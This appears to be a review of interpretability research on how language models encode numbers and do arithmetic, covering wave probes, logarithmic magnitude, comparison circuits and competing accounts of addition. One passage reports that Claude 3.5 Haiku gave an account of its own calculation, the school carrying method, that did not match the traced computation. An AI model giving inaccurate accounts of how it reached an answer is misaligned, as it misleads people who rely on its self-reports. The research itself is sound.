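The choice between digit circles and a helix may not matter much for learning arithmetic. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) steered a model's number representations towards a chosen shape during training. One circle per digit helped almost as much as a helix, scoring 84.9% compared with 88.2%. Both shapes provide place value, which a model with one token per number would otherwise have to learn.

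### Reading exact numbers with waves

*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier errors in reading numbers from models' activations came from the linear probes researchers had used, rather than from models storing numbers imprecisely. The probes' estimates rose and fell with the true number but were rarely exact.

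They studied the input embeddings of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all of which have one token for each number from 0 to 999. Their probe compresses an embedding to 100 values and compares the result with a pattern for each of the 1,000 numbers. It builds every pattern from the same fixed set of sine and cosine waves, so it has a pattern for 512 even if 512 was not in its training data. This is essential because each model has only one embedding per number, so every test number is new to the probe.

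The wave probe decoded the numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the models. It consistently beat a linear probe, a logarithmic probe and a probe of the same design that used binary digits instead of waves. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, as expected. Embeddings may still have a linear component, but a line is too imprecise to identify the exact number.

One model, OLMo 2 32B, did not fit the pattern. Its embeddings showed little sign of waves and the probe did poorly on them, yet it got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A model can therefore add well without clear waves in its embeddings, although it might still form them in later layers.

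Kadlčík and colleagues also checked whether badly stored numbers cause arithmetic errors. In OLMo 2 13B, 41% of the wrong additions involved a number that the probe had misread, compared with only 1% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread just four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. The researchers adjusted these four embeddings until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on calculations involving these numbers then fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. This is direct evidence that the wave pattern helps with arithmetic, but it covers only four numbers in one small model.

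### The same waves in different models

Štefánik and colleagues compared the embeddings of eight models from the same three families. Two models can arrange numbers in the same way even if their vectors differ, so the researchers measured the similarities between numbers within each model and then compared those similarities across models. They agreed more closely than the similarities between 1,000 randomly chosen word pieces.

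Štefánik and colleagues also ranked the waves in each model by strength, and the 63 strongest were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so the exact match is partly a result of that choice. Random word pieces did not show the same agreement. All eight models have one token per number up to 999, so the comparison does not cover models that split numbers into single digits.

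Within a model, the waves change little from layer to layer. A probe trained on one layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model could usually decode numbers from the others, except the first and last. The text used to train the probe mattered more than the layer. Probes trained on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical records, also worked on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic did not work well on ordinary text.

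Štefánik and colleagues then tried to correct wrong answers by strengthening the waves. For each number y they constructed an artificial activation e(y) that their probe read as y. When a model was going to get a multiplication or division wrong, they mixed in the artificial activation for the correct answer:

new activation = α·h + (1 − α)·e(y),

where h is the original activation and α sets the proportions. In the best cases among three models, this corrected 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors.

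The method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, so it is not a practical way to improve a model. It shows that later layers can use an answer encoded as waves, but not that weak waves caused the original mistake. The repair of the four embeddings is better evidence that weak waves were the cause, because it did not give the model any answers.

Štefánik and colleagues also intervened without inserting the answer. They looked for layers of Llama 3.2 3B where the probe could often read the correct result just before the layer but not after it, and removed each one separately. For multiplication, removing layer 4 raised accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%, but removing either of two other layers did not help. For division, each of the three removals reduced errors, by 27 to 64%.

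## How is the size of a number represented?

Language models hold an estimate of a number's size in addition to its digits. A linear probe can read this estimate, which over wide ranges mostly follows a logarithmic scale, so 10 and 100 are about as far apart as 100 and 1,000. Models use the estimate to compare numbers, but it is too rough for exact arithmetic. Researchers have variously described the encoding as linear, logarithmic and not continuous, partly because their methods measure different things.

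Such estimates are older than large language models. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues estimated the sizes of numbers up to 1,000 from GloVe and word2vec word embeddings.

### Logarithmic spacing and Weber's law

On an evenly spaced scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 110. On a logarithmic scale, the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio. The table uses logarithms to base 2, so each doubling adds 1.

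| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Distance on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 and 110 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 20 and 100 | 80 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 2 | 1 |

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 10 and 20 is about seven times as wide as the gap between 100 and 110, so a model that spaces numbers this way should confuse 100 and 110 more easily than 10 and 20. If noise shifts every position by 0.1 on a base-2 scale, 10 becomes 10.7 and 100 becomes 107, so errors grow in proportion to the number.

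Human perception often works this way. Weber's law, which dates from 1834, says that the smallest difference a person can notice is a fixed share of the starting amount:

ΔS / S = k.

The constant k is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 can just tell 10 from 12, or 100 from 120. They can easily tell 10 from 20, but not 100 from 110. Equal noise everywhere on a logarithmic scale would produce Weber's law. But the law describes behaviour, so researchers have to test it separately from the spacing of activations.

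### Reading size with a linear probe

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. They trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number, because the numbers themselves varied too widely for stable results.

The probes' estimates correlated strongly with the true values in every layer. Small neural networks did no better as probes, so the researchers concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. The encoding is also imprecise, since fewer than half of the estimates were within 1% of the right number. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the estimates mostly reflected how many digits the number had, but by layer 10 they were close to the true values.

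Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by pushing Mistral 7B's activations along the probe's direction while it wrote the answer. In layers 14 to 19, this made the answer larger in 73% of cases. For example, the model answered 2936 + 3519 with 12515 instead of 6455. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the test shows that the direction influences size but not that it sets a particular value.

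A patching experiment suggests that addition relies on individual digits instead. Mistral processes 5678 one digit at a time, and a probe on its activation at the 7 can recover the number so far, 567. Zhu and colleagues replaced that activation with the one at the third digit of 9999. The model's answer to 5678 + 1234 changed from 6912 to 6932, which is the sum of 5698 and 1234. The answer changed as if only the tens digit of 5678 had been replaced, although the new activation also encoded the number 999.

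*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) used the same kind of probe on numbers in ordinary and scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². In Mistral 7B, the typical error was 2.3% on artificial prompts and 19% on scientific papers. A probe trained on one notation did much worse on the other, but a probe trained on both did well. The two notations therefore share some direction for size, but a probe trained on only one of them doesn't necessarily find it.

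### Looking at the main direction of variation

A linear probe finds a direction that fits the scale the researcher chose for the numbers. To study how numbers are spaced without choosing a scale first, *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) uses principal component analysis, which doesn't use the numbers' values.

Their prompts had the form "57=57, 1004=1004, 12=12, 998=", and they examined the activation at the last equals sign. They grouped the numbers around powers of ten and measured the steps between neighboring groups, such as from about 100 to 1,000 and from there to 10,000. The scaling index β is the factor by which each step is larger than the one before. It is 1 on a logarithmic scale, where all steps are equal, and 10 on a linear scale, where each step is ten times the previous one. A value below 1 means that large numbers are packed more tightly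 than on a logarithmic scale.

AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the measurement with partial least squares, which finds directions that vary with a chosen target, in this case the number itself.

| Model | β, principal components | β, partial least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
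| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Along the main direction, the spacing is roughly logarithmic or tighter. The value for Llama 3.1 8B means little, because the numbers were barely in order along that direction (a rank correlation of 0.41, versus more than 0.9 in the other models). Choosing the direction with partial least squares instead gives a higher β in every model, though the estimate for Mistral is very uncertain. The spacing in the same model can therefore look logarithmic or closer to even, depending on how researchers choose the direction.

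Larger numbers also take more tokens, so the main direction might reflect length rather than size. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random strings of letters with matching lengths. These strings did not form an ordered line in Llama 2 7B, but they did in Pythia 2.8B, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as for numbers. In Pythia, the first principal component explained about twice as much of the variation for numbers as for letters, but length alone could still account for much of the compression.

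### Is there a continuous scale at all?

Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*. They argue that size is one-dimensional, so in a good representation nearly all the variation between numbers should lie along one direction.

The researchers tested seven commercial embedding models from Google, OpenAI and Voyage AI. These models turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search, so the results may not apply to the activations of a model that generates text. For decimals between 0 and 1, a linear probe recovered the values with an R² of at least 0.95, but the first principal component never explained more than 36% of the variation. In a plot of the integers from −1,000 to 1,000, the first component showed little except a number's sign.

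The low share of variation shows that the vectors contain much besides size, but not that they change abruptly from one number to the next. For example, a wave with period 100 changes smoothly but spreads its variation equally over two directions, so its first component would explain only 50% of the variation. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that periodic features count as noise in their measures. To test continuity, they would have to check whether close values such as 0.499 and 0.500 have close vectors.

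### Numbers, durations and distances

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examines both spacing and behaviour, mainly in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Cacioli tested 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. He placed each in five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and averaged the resulting activations.

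Cacioli measured the distance between the full activations for every pair of numbers x and y, instead of looking for a direction, and compared these distances with two predictions. The distance should grow with |x − y| if the spacing is even, or with |log x − log y| if it is logarithmic. This method covers the whole activation, but it can't show which part the model uses.

In the second half of the two models' layers, logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing for all 96 combinations of model, magnitude and layer. For numbers in the best layers of Llama, it explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance, compared with 14 to 32% for even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fitted better in every layer examined in a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, although the fit was weaker. For durations, a power law, which compresses large values less than a logarithm does, fitted slightly better in some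 layers.

Cacioli also checked whether digit count could explain the result, since 100 is larger than 20 and also has more digits. Log magnitude accounted for 55 to 63% of the variation in distance and digit count for 8 to 15%, each after controlling for the other. Digit count is therefore unlikely to explain the result in these models.

However, this result provides little evidence for or against the digit circles and periodic features. The only number above 9 in the test that does not end in 0 is 15. The others all share a single point on each of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so differences between them could not reveal those circles even if they were strong. Cacioli planned to look for periodic patterns only if the other formulas fitted badly, so never ran that check.

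Cacioli tested the models' behaviour by asking them which of two quantities was larger. The number questions used different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", so that the models could not answer by comparing digits.

| Magnitude | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% |

On numbers, Llama's Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of about 0.10 to 0.25, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Its accuracy also depended only modestly on the ratio between the numbers, rising from 75% when they differed by 5% to 89% when one was three times the other. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and the difference between the numbers predicted its answers better than the ratio did. Logarithmic spacing therefore does not guarantee behaviour that follows Weber's law.

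Both models did no better than chance when comparing durations and distances, even though their activations were spaced logarithmically. But these questions mixed units, as in "1 year" and "200 days", so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes. Cacioli found that equal amounts in different units had less similar activations than different amounts in the same unit. The study plan called for a single-unit test if this happened, but Cacioli did not run it.

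The mixed units also weaken the evidence about spacing. If activations group durations by unit, the groups for seconds, minutes, hours and days form a rough logarithmic scale, so some of the apparent spacing may come from the unit words. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines how numbers and units separately affect models' comparisons of quantities.

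Finally, Cacioli changed the activations along a direction for log magnitude and measured how much the probability of the answer moved. In layer 5 of Llama, the effect was 4.1 times that of a random direction. In layer 23, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, it was only 1.2 times. The difference between layers was much smaller in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of a random direction in layer 13 and 2.3 times in layer 22.

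These effects are small, even in layer 5 of Llama, where the probability moved by only 2.8 percentage points. Cacioli also fitted the direction to 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many directions fit perfectly, so a different direction might have had more effect in the later layers.

### Do the linear and logarithmic findings conflict?

Cacioli suggests that the findings of Zhu and colleagues and of AlQuabeh and colleagues are both correct. On this account, the spacing is logarithmic overall, but a logarithmic curve is almost straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can still recover the values.

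This explanation misdescribes the earlier work. Cacioli says that Zhu and colleagues found a better fit with linear than with logarithmic targets, but all their probes predicted the logarithm:

w·h + b = log₂ x.

The word "linear" in their title refers to the left side, which is linear in the activation h, while the right side is logarithmic in the number x. Such a probe works when numbers are logarithmically spaced along some direction, so its success agrees with the findings of AlQuabeh and colleagues.

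A logarithmic scale is almost even over short ranges, but that would also not be enough to explain the probe's success, because the numbers that Zhu and colleagues used ran from 10 to nearly 10 billion. On a logarithmic scale, 105 lies 51% of the way from 100 to 110, but 505, the midpoint between 10 and 1,000, lies 85% of the way along that range.

Not all results show logarithmic spacing. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix study, the numbers from 0 to 99 were almost evenly spaced along the main direction in GPT-J. The partial least squares results also show directions with more even spacing than the main one. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so it can contain both an evenly spaced scale and a logarithmic one. The evidence for logarithmic spacing is strongest for numbers that span several powers of ten, and for the later layers that Cacioli examined.

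### How a model compares two numbers

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) is an early account of how a language model compares numbers. It studies GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that is very weak by current standards, using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits 1732 into the tokens 17 and 32, so any number from 33 to 99 is a sensible next token. On average, the model gave valid end years 82 percentage points more total probability than invalid ones.

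The researchers traced the computation in two main steps:

1. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year, 32, to the final position.
2. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 use it to raise the scores of later years. Those in layers 9 and 10 favour all years after 32, and the one in layer 11 favours roughly the next 50.

The comparison takes more than one neuron, because each neuron can only strengthen or weaken one fixed pattern of scores, and the correct pattern has a different cutoff for each start year. Adding the outputs of the ten most important neurons in layer 10 gives a rough version of the correct pattern.

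To test this account, Hanna and colleagues fed the original prompt only through these components and their connections. They gave the rest of the model a prompt with the start year 1701, which would make almost any end year valid. The model kept 89.5% of its original performance. When they swapped the two prompts, the model favoured invalid years.

The mechanism is narrower than a general ability to compare numbers. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 uses the same components and wrongly predicts a start year later than 1732. The start years formed an ordered curve in the activations, but deleting the curve's main directions hardly affected performance, so Hanna and colleagues could not show that the model used this geometry. They also leave open whether the MLPs work like a memorised table.

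Hindupur and colleagues established a causal role for size in a more capable model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompts ended in phrases such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". In layer 14, one attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The relevant part of the activation there is

x = v₁f₁(60) + v₂f₂(10),

where v₁ and v₂ are two nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ give the position of each number along its direction. Together the numbers form a point in a plane. Pairs whose first number is larger lie on one side of a line and the other pairs lie on the opposite side.

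The MLP in layer 14 makes comparisons within limited ranges of numbers. Neurons in layer 15 combine these comparisons into an answer that works across the whole range. Changing the numbers' positions in the plane had much less effect when just 12 neurons in these two layers were kept at their original values.

When the model compares two numbers, it represents the position of the larger one, not its value. Hindupur and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a run with 60 and 10 into a run with 3 and 10, and the model answered 3. The copied activations encoded that the first number was larger, and the model then retrieved the first number from the current prompt.

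This timing may explain why Cacioli found weaker effects in later layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the result of the comparison is available after layer 15 of 28. If Llama also finishes comparing numbers about halfway through, changing their represented size in layer 23 would be too late to affect the comparison.

A model can also encode which number is larger and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi and colleagues had seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters compare pairs such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right only 50 to 70% of the time when the notations differed, but made no mistakes when they matched. In every model, a probe at the end of the question identified the larger number with more than 93% accuracy.

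The probe could sometimes tell which number was larger even when separate estimates of the two sizes were too noisy to settle the comparison. Comparing those estimates was no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always named the second number, whatever its value, so their errors did not come from poor estimates of size. GPT-4.1, a larger model that does not write out its reasoning before answering, was right 94% of the time.

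### Birth years, populations and other attributes

A model can also represent a quantity that is not in its prompt, such as a person's year of birth. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) looked for such quantities in the activations at the names of people and places. Seven directions in Llama 2 13B's activations together predicted the model's stated birth years with an R² of 0.91. Predictions also worked well for death years, populations, latitudes and longitudes, but less well for elevations.

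The researchers then shifted the activations along single directions and asked the model for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper and the population of Zittau, a German town. A shift of 1 or −1 corresponds to the limits of the range they had chosen from their training examples.

| Shift | Popper's birth year | Zittau's population |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
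| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.4 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.6 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The answers rise or fall as expected, but in uneven steps, so moving along the direction doesn't set an exact value. The model seems more likely to output familiar numbers, such as 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which are well-known figures for the populations of China and the world.

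The shift also affects attributes other than the one it targets. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation between the shift and the answer was 0.85 for the targeted attribute and 0.58 for others. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Some side effects are expected, because a person born later usually dies later. But the small gap in the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that its attributes partly share a general direction from small to large.

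El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues tested whether models also use these directions to compare two people (*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, 2024). They asked Llama 3 8B questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" and shifted the activation at the second name along a birth-year direction. This changed more yes-or-no answers than a shift in a random direction, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B showed similar effects for birth years.

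For latitudes in Llama 3 8B, the effect was much closer to that of a random direction. The model was also right on only 56% of latitude comparisons with the best prompt, compared with about 75% for birth and death years. The researchers counted every changed answer, whether or not it changed in the way expected from the shift. Their results show that the birth-year direction affects the comparison, but they don't show how accurately the model compares the two years.

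## How do models add two numbers?

Language models seem to add small numbers using several processes that run in parallel. Some work out the last digit of the sum, others estimate its size, and later layers combine the results into an answer. Researchers have described this method as rotating the circles in number representations, as applying a collection of simple rules, and as combining a rough estimate with a lookup table. Most of the evidence comes from models adding two numbers below 100 without writing out any steps.

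### Adding by angles

The idea of adding by rotation comes from small networks trained on modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training, but eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

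It places each number on several circles. If a is at angle α on one of them and b is at angle β, then the sum belongs at α + β. The network only has the coordinates of the two points, but two identities from trigonometry turn these into the coordinates of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The network then scores every possible answer c. If c is at angle γ, its score on this circle is

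cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ,

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The scoring step is easy for a network because cos γ and sin γ never change and can be stored as weights. The first two identities are harder because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that for 55 + 71, if the network used a single circle with consecutive numbers next to each other, the wrong answers 12 and 14 would score almost as high as the right answer, 13. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps apart. If all five circles count equally, 13 scores 5, while 12 and 14 each score about −2.

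The formula with these five circles explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, performance improved slightly.

However, a network can represent numbers on circles without adding angles this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the Clock and found a second one, the Pizza, in similar networks that added modulo 59. The Pizza starts by averaging the two points. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre at the angle (α + β)/2. This line depends only on the sum, and the network can find it without multiplying. The method is weaker when the two points are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is near the centre, where the direction is hard to read. The scores therefore shrink by a factor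 of |cos((α − β)/2)|.

This factor distinguishes the methods, because the score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are only in the Pizza method. The score did not depend on that distance in a network with ordinary attention, which can multiply, but it did in a network with fixed attention. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores on a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Both networks had circular embeddings.

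### 37 + 48 on four circles

The same method works for ordinary sums if the circles have periods that suit decimal numbers. The table shows 37 and 48 being added on the four circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark used in their helix.

| Period | Angle of 37 | Angle of 48 | Sum of the angles, without whole turns | Numbers from 0 to 99 at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | all odd numbers |
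| 5 | 144° | 216° | 0° | numbers ending in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | 85 |

On the circle with period 100, for example, the first identity gives

(−0.685)(−0.992) − (0.729)(0.125) = 0.588,

which is the cosine of 306°.

This calculation has no separate step for carrying the 1 from 7 + 8 = 15. The model adds the whole values 37 and 48 on the period-100 circle, so the total there already includes the carry. On the period-10 circle, 15 lands on the same point as 5, so the carry is lost.

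The scores of the candidate answers show which mistakes are most likely. This table assumes that the four circles count equally.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 75 or 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 84 or 86 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 80 or 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The next-highest scores go to numbers 10 away from the correct answer, while the numbers right next to it score much lower. The number 185 would also score 4, so the four circles alone are not enough to rule it out.

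### The Clock algorithm in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds numbers in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few attention heads read this helix and raise the score of the answer.

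In patching experiments, the helix could largely replace the real activation, which supports the first step. To test the second, the researchers patched attention heads at the last token. Patching just 20 of the model's 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of these heads mainly carried a and b, five carried the finished sum to the output, and four did some of both. Replacing each head's output with the helices it was supposed to carry preserved almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect.

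The third and fourth steps depend on the MLPs, which matter more than the attention heads. From layer 14 to layer 18, a helix for a + b fits the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and these outputs affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the MLPs affect the answer more directly. Neurons before layer 19 mostly read a and b, while those from layer 19 on mostly read a + b.

GPT-J got 80% of the test sums right when the researchers held all but about 1% of its neurons at their average values. The inputs to the remaining neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing these inputs with waves fitted to them preserved about 75% of the performance, so the waves describe most, but not all, of what the neurons respond to.

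GPT-J's mistakes also fit the scores in the table above. Its wrong answers were 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Errors of −10 were no more common when the units digits added up to more than 10, so a missed carry does not seem to be the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect the last step, because the final scores have a strong period of 10 and are usually slightly higher for smaller numbers.

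The researchers could not find the calculation in the third step. They suggest that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but they did not isolate the multiplication. A method like the Pizza would also produce a helix for a + b, so finding that helix does not show how the model computed it. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The researchers suspect that Llama's MLPs, which have a different design, use additional methods.

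### Multiplication inside Llama's MLP

Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, whereas a neuron in GPT-J computes only one. A gated neuron could therefore produce a term such as cos α cos β by computing one factor from a and the other from b.

Feucht and colleagues studied addition in Llama-3.1-8B. They swapped parts of activations between prompts and found that the addition happens in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. In that MLP, 28 neurons do most of the addition, in separate groups for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron pushes the activation in a fixed direction, and the pushes within a group add up to a vector at the angle of the sum. For 18 + 4, the period-10 group's vector should point to 72°, the position of 22.

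In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one input in each factor, as the identities would suggest. In plain addition, all of them read both inputs in both factors. Multiplying those factors still produces terms like cos α cos β, but also others that the neurons would have to cancel between them. The result supplies the multiplication missing from the account of GPT-J, although the products do not match the identities term by term.

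### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argue that these models combine many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than using a general algorithm or memorised answers.

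When Llama 3 8B calculates 226 − 68 = 158, it uses a neuron in layer 24 that responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even or falls within a certain range. Each neuron raises the score of 158 only slightly or passes on information that later neurons use, and together they make 158 the most likely answer.

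The researchers patched neurons one at a time at the equals sign to find which ones affected the answer. The top 200 in each layer, about 1.5%, were enough for the model to compute most answers. The researchers then used an automatic procedure to compare the inputs that activated each of these neurons with a list of possible rules, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

Nikankin and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the model relies on the rules. In the first, they switched off all neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other problems. In the second, they switched off neurons chosen for each problem because their rules applied to it. This lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules.

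The researchers also found that the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on problems the model got wrong than on those it got right. The model did not fail for lack of matching rules, since the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average.

The list of rules came from patterns that people could recognise in plots of the neurons' activity. A neuron that responds to even numbers would match a rule on this list whether it works alone or as part of a circle with period 2. So although the experiments show that the neurons are necessary, they are weaker evidence that the neurons form an unordered collection.

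### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The third account is of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic that is probably larger than the open models above. Researchers trained a second network to imitate its MLPs using features that are easier to interpret than neurons, then traced which features led to the answer 95.

They found two main paths from the numbers to the answer:

- A rough path combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
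- A precise path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The features that combine two last digits work like entries in a memorised table of one-digit sums.

The researchers tested the paths by reversing the activity of individual groups of features in the real model. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the precise path weakened but the rough one stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which is about the right size and has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, but by the same logic it should have been 92, so the effects are not perfectly regular.

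The 6 + 9 feature is also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

There is a mathematical reason for the table. Suppose a feature should respond whenever the sum is 5, and its input is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. The combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 equals the combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems use the same four contributions. If the feature responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The table avoids this by adding an intermediate step for particular pairs of digits.

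A gated neuron multiplies its readings, so it does not have this limitation. The lookup table may therefore partly reflect the features the researchers chose. Their second network also reproduced the MLPs' outputs with an error of about 22%.

When the researchers asked the model how it had arrived at 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. But when they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same rough and precise paths as before. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its training text contains many descriptions of the school method, so it can reproduce one without access to its own calculation. The finding concerns explanations given after the answer, since a model that writes out the carrying step by step before answering can use what it has written.

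### Are these accounts compatible?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier studies into two camps, one that finds algorithms and one that finds heuristics. Much of the evidence fits both. A neuron that follows a wave with period 10, but is active only near the top of the wave, responds to sums that end in one or a few particular digits. Nikankin and colleagues would classify it as a rule about the last digit, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as part of a circle. Likewise, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be following a much longer wave and be active only near its top. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the precise path determines the last digit, as the period-10 circle does, and the rough path estimates the size of the sum, as the longer periods and the line do.

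The Clock and Pizza algorithms may be two versions of one method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as ways to carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the addition circuit consists of several interacting mechanisms rather than a single one.

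The bag-of-heuristics and Clock accounts disagree about whether neurons are coordinated. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron independently supports the answers that match its own rule. In the Clock, neurons with the same period have to work together, because their outputs point to the right angle only when added up. The groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B work together as in the Clock, which is the best evidence so far that at least one language model has more than a loose collection of rules.

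The waves probably don't fully explain how models add. Claude 3.5 Haiku has important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which a few waves cannot describe. In GPT-J, the fitted waves lost about a quarter of the neurons' performance.

Researchers could test positions between whole numbers to tell a table of last digits from a rotation, since the two give identical results for whole numbers. If they moved the last digit of 36 to 234° on the period-10 circle, halfway between 6 and 7, a rotation by the 324° of the 9 would put the sum at 198°, halfway between 5 and 6. A table should be more likely to jump from 5 to 6. To tell the Clock from the Pizza, researchers could check whether a language model's confidence depends on the distance between the two numbers being added, as Zhong and colleagues did in small networks.

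All three accounts are also based mainly on numbers that fit into one token. Models that write one digit at a time also have to anticipate carries. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a graded signal in Qwen3-4B for how close the digits to the right are to producing a carry.

### Subtraction and multiplication

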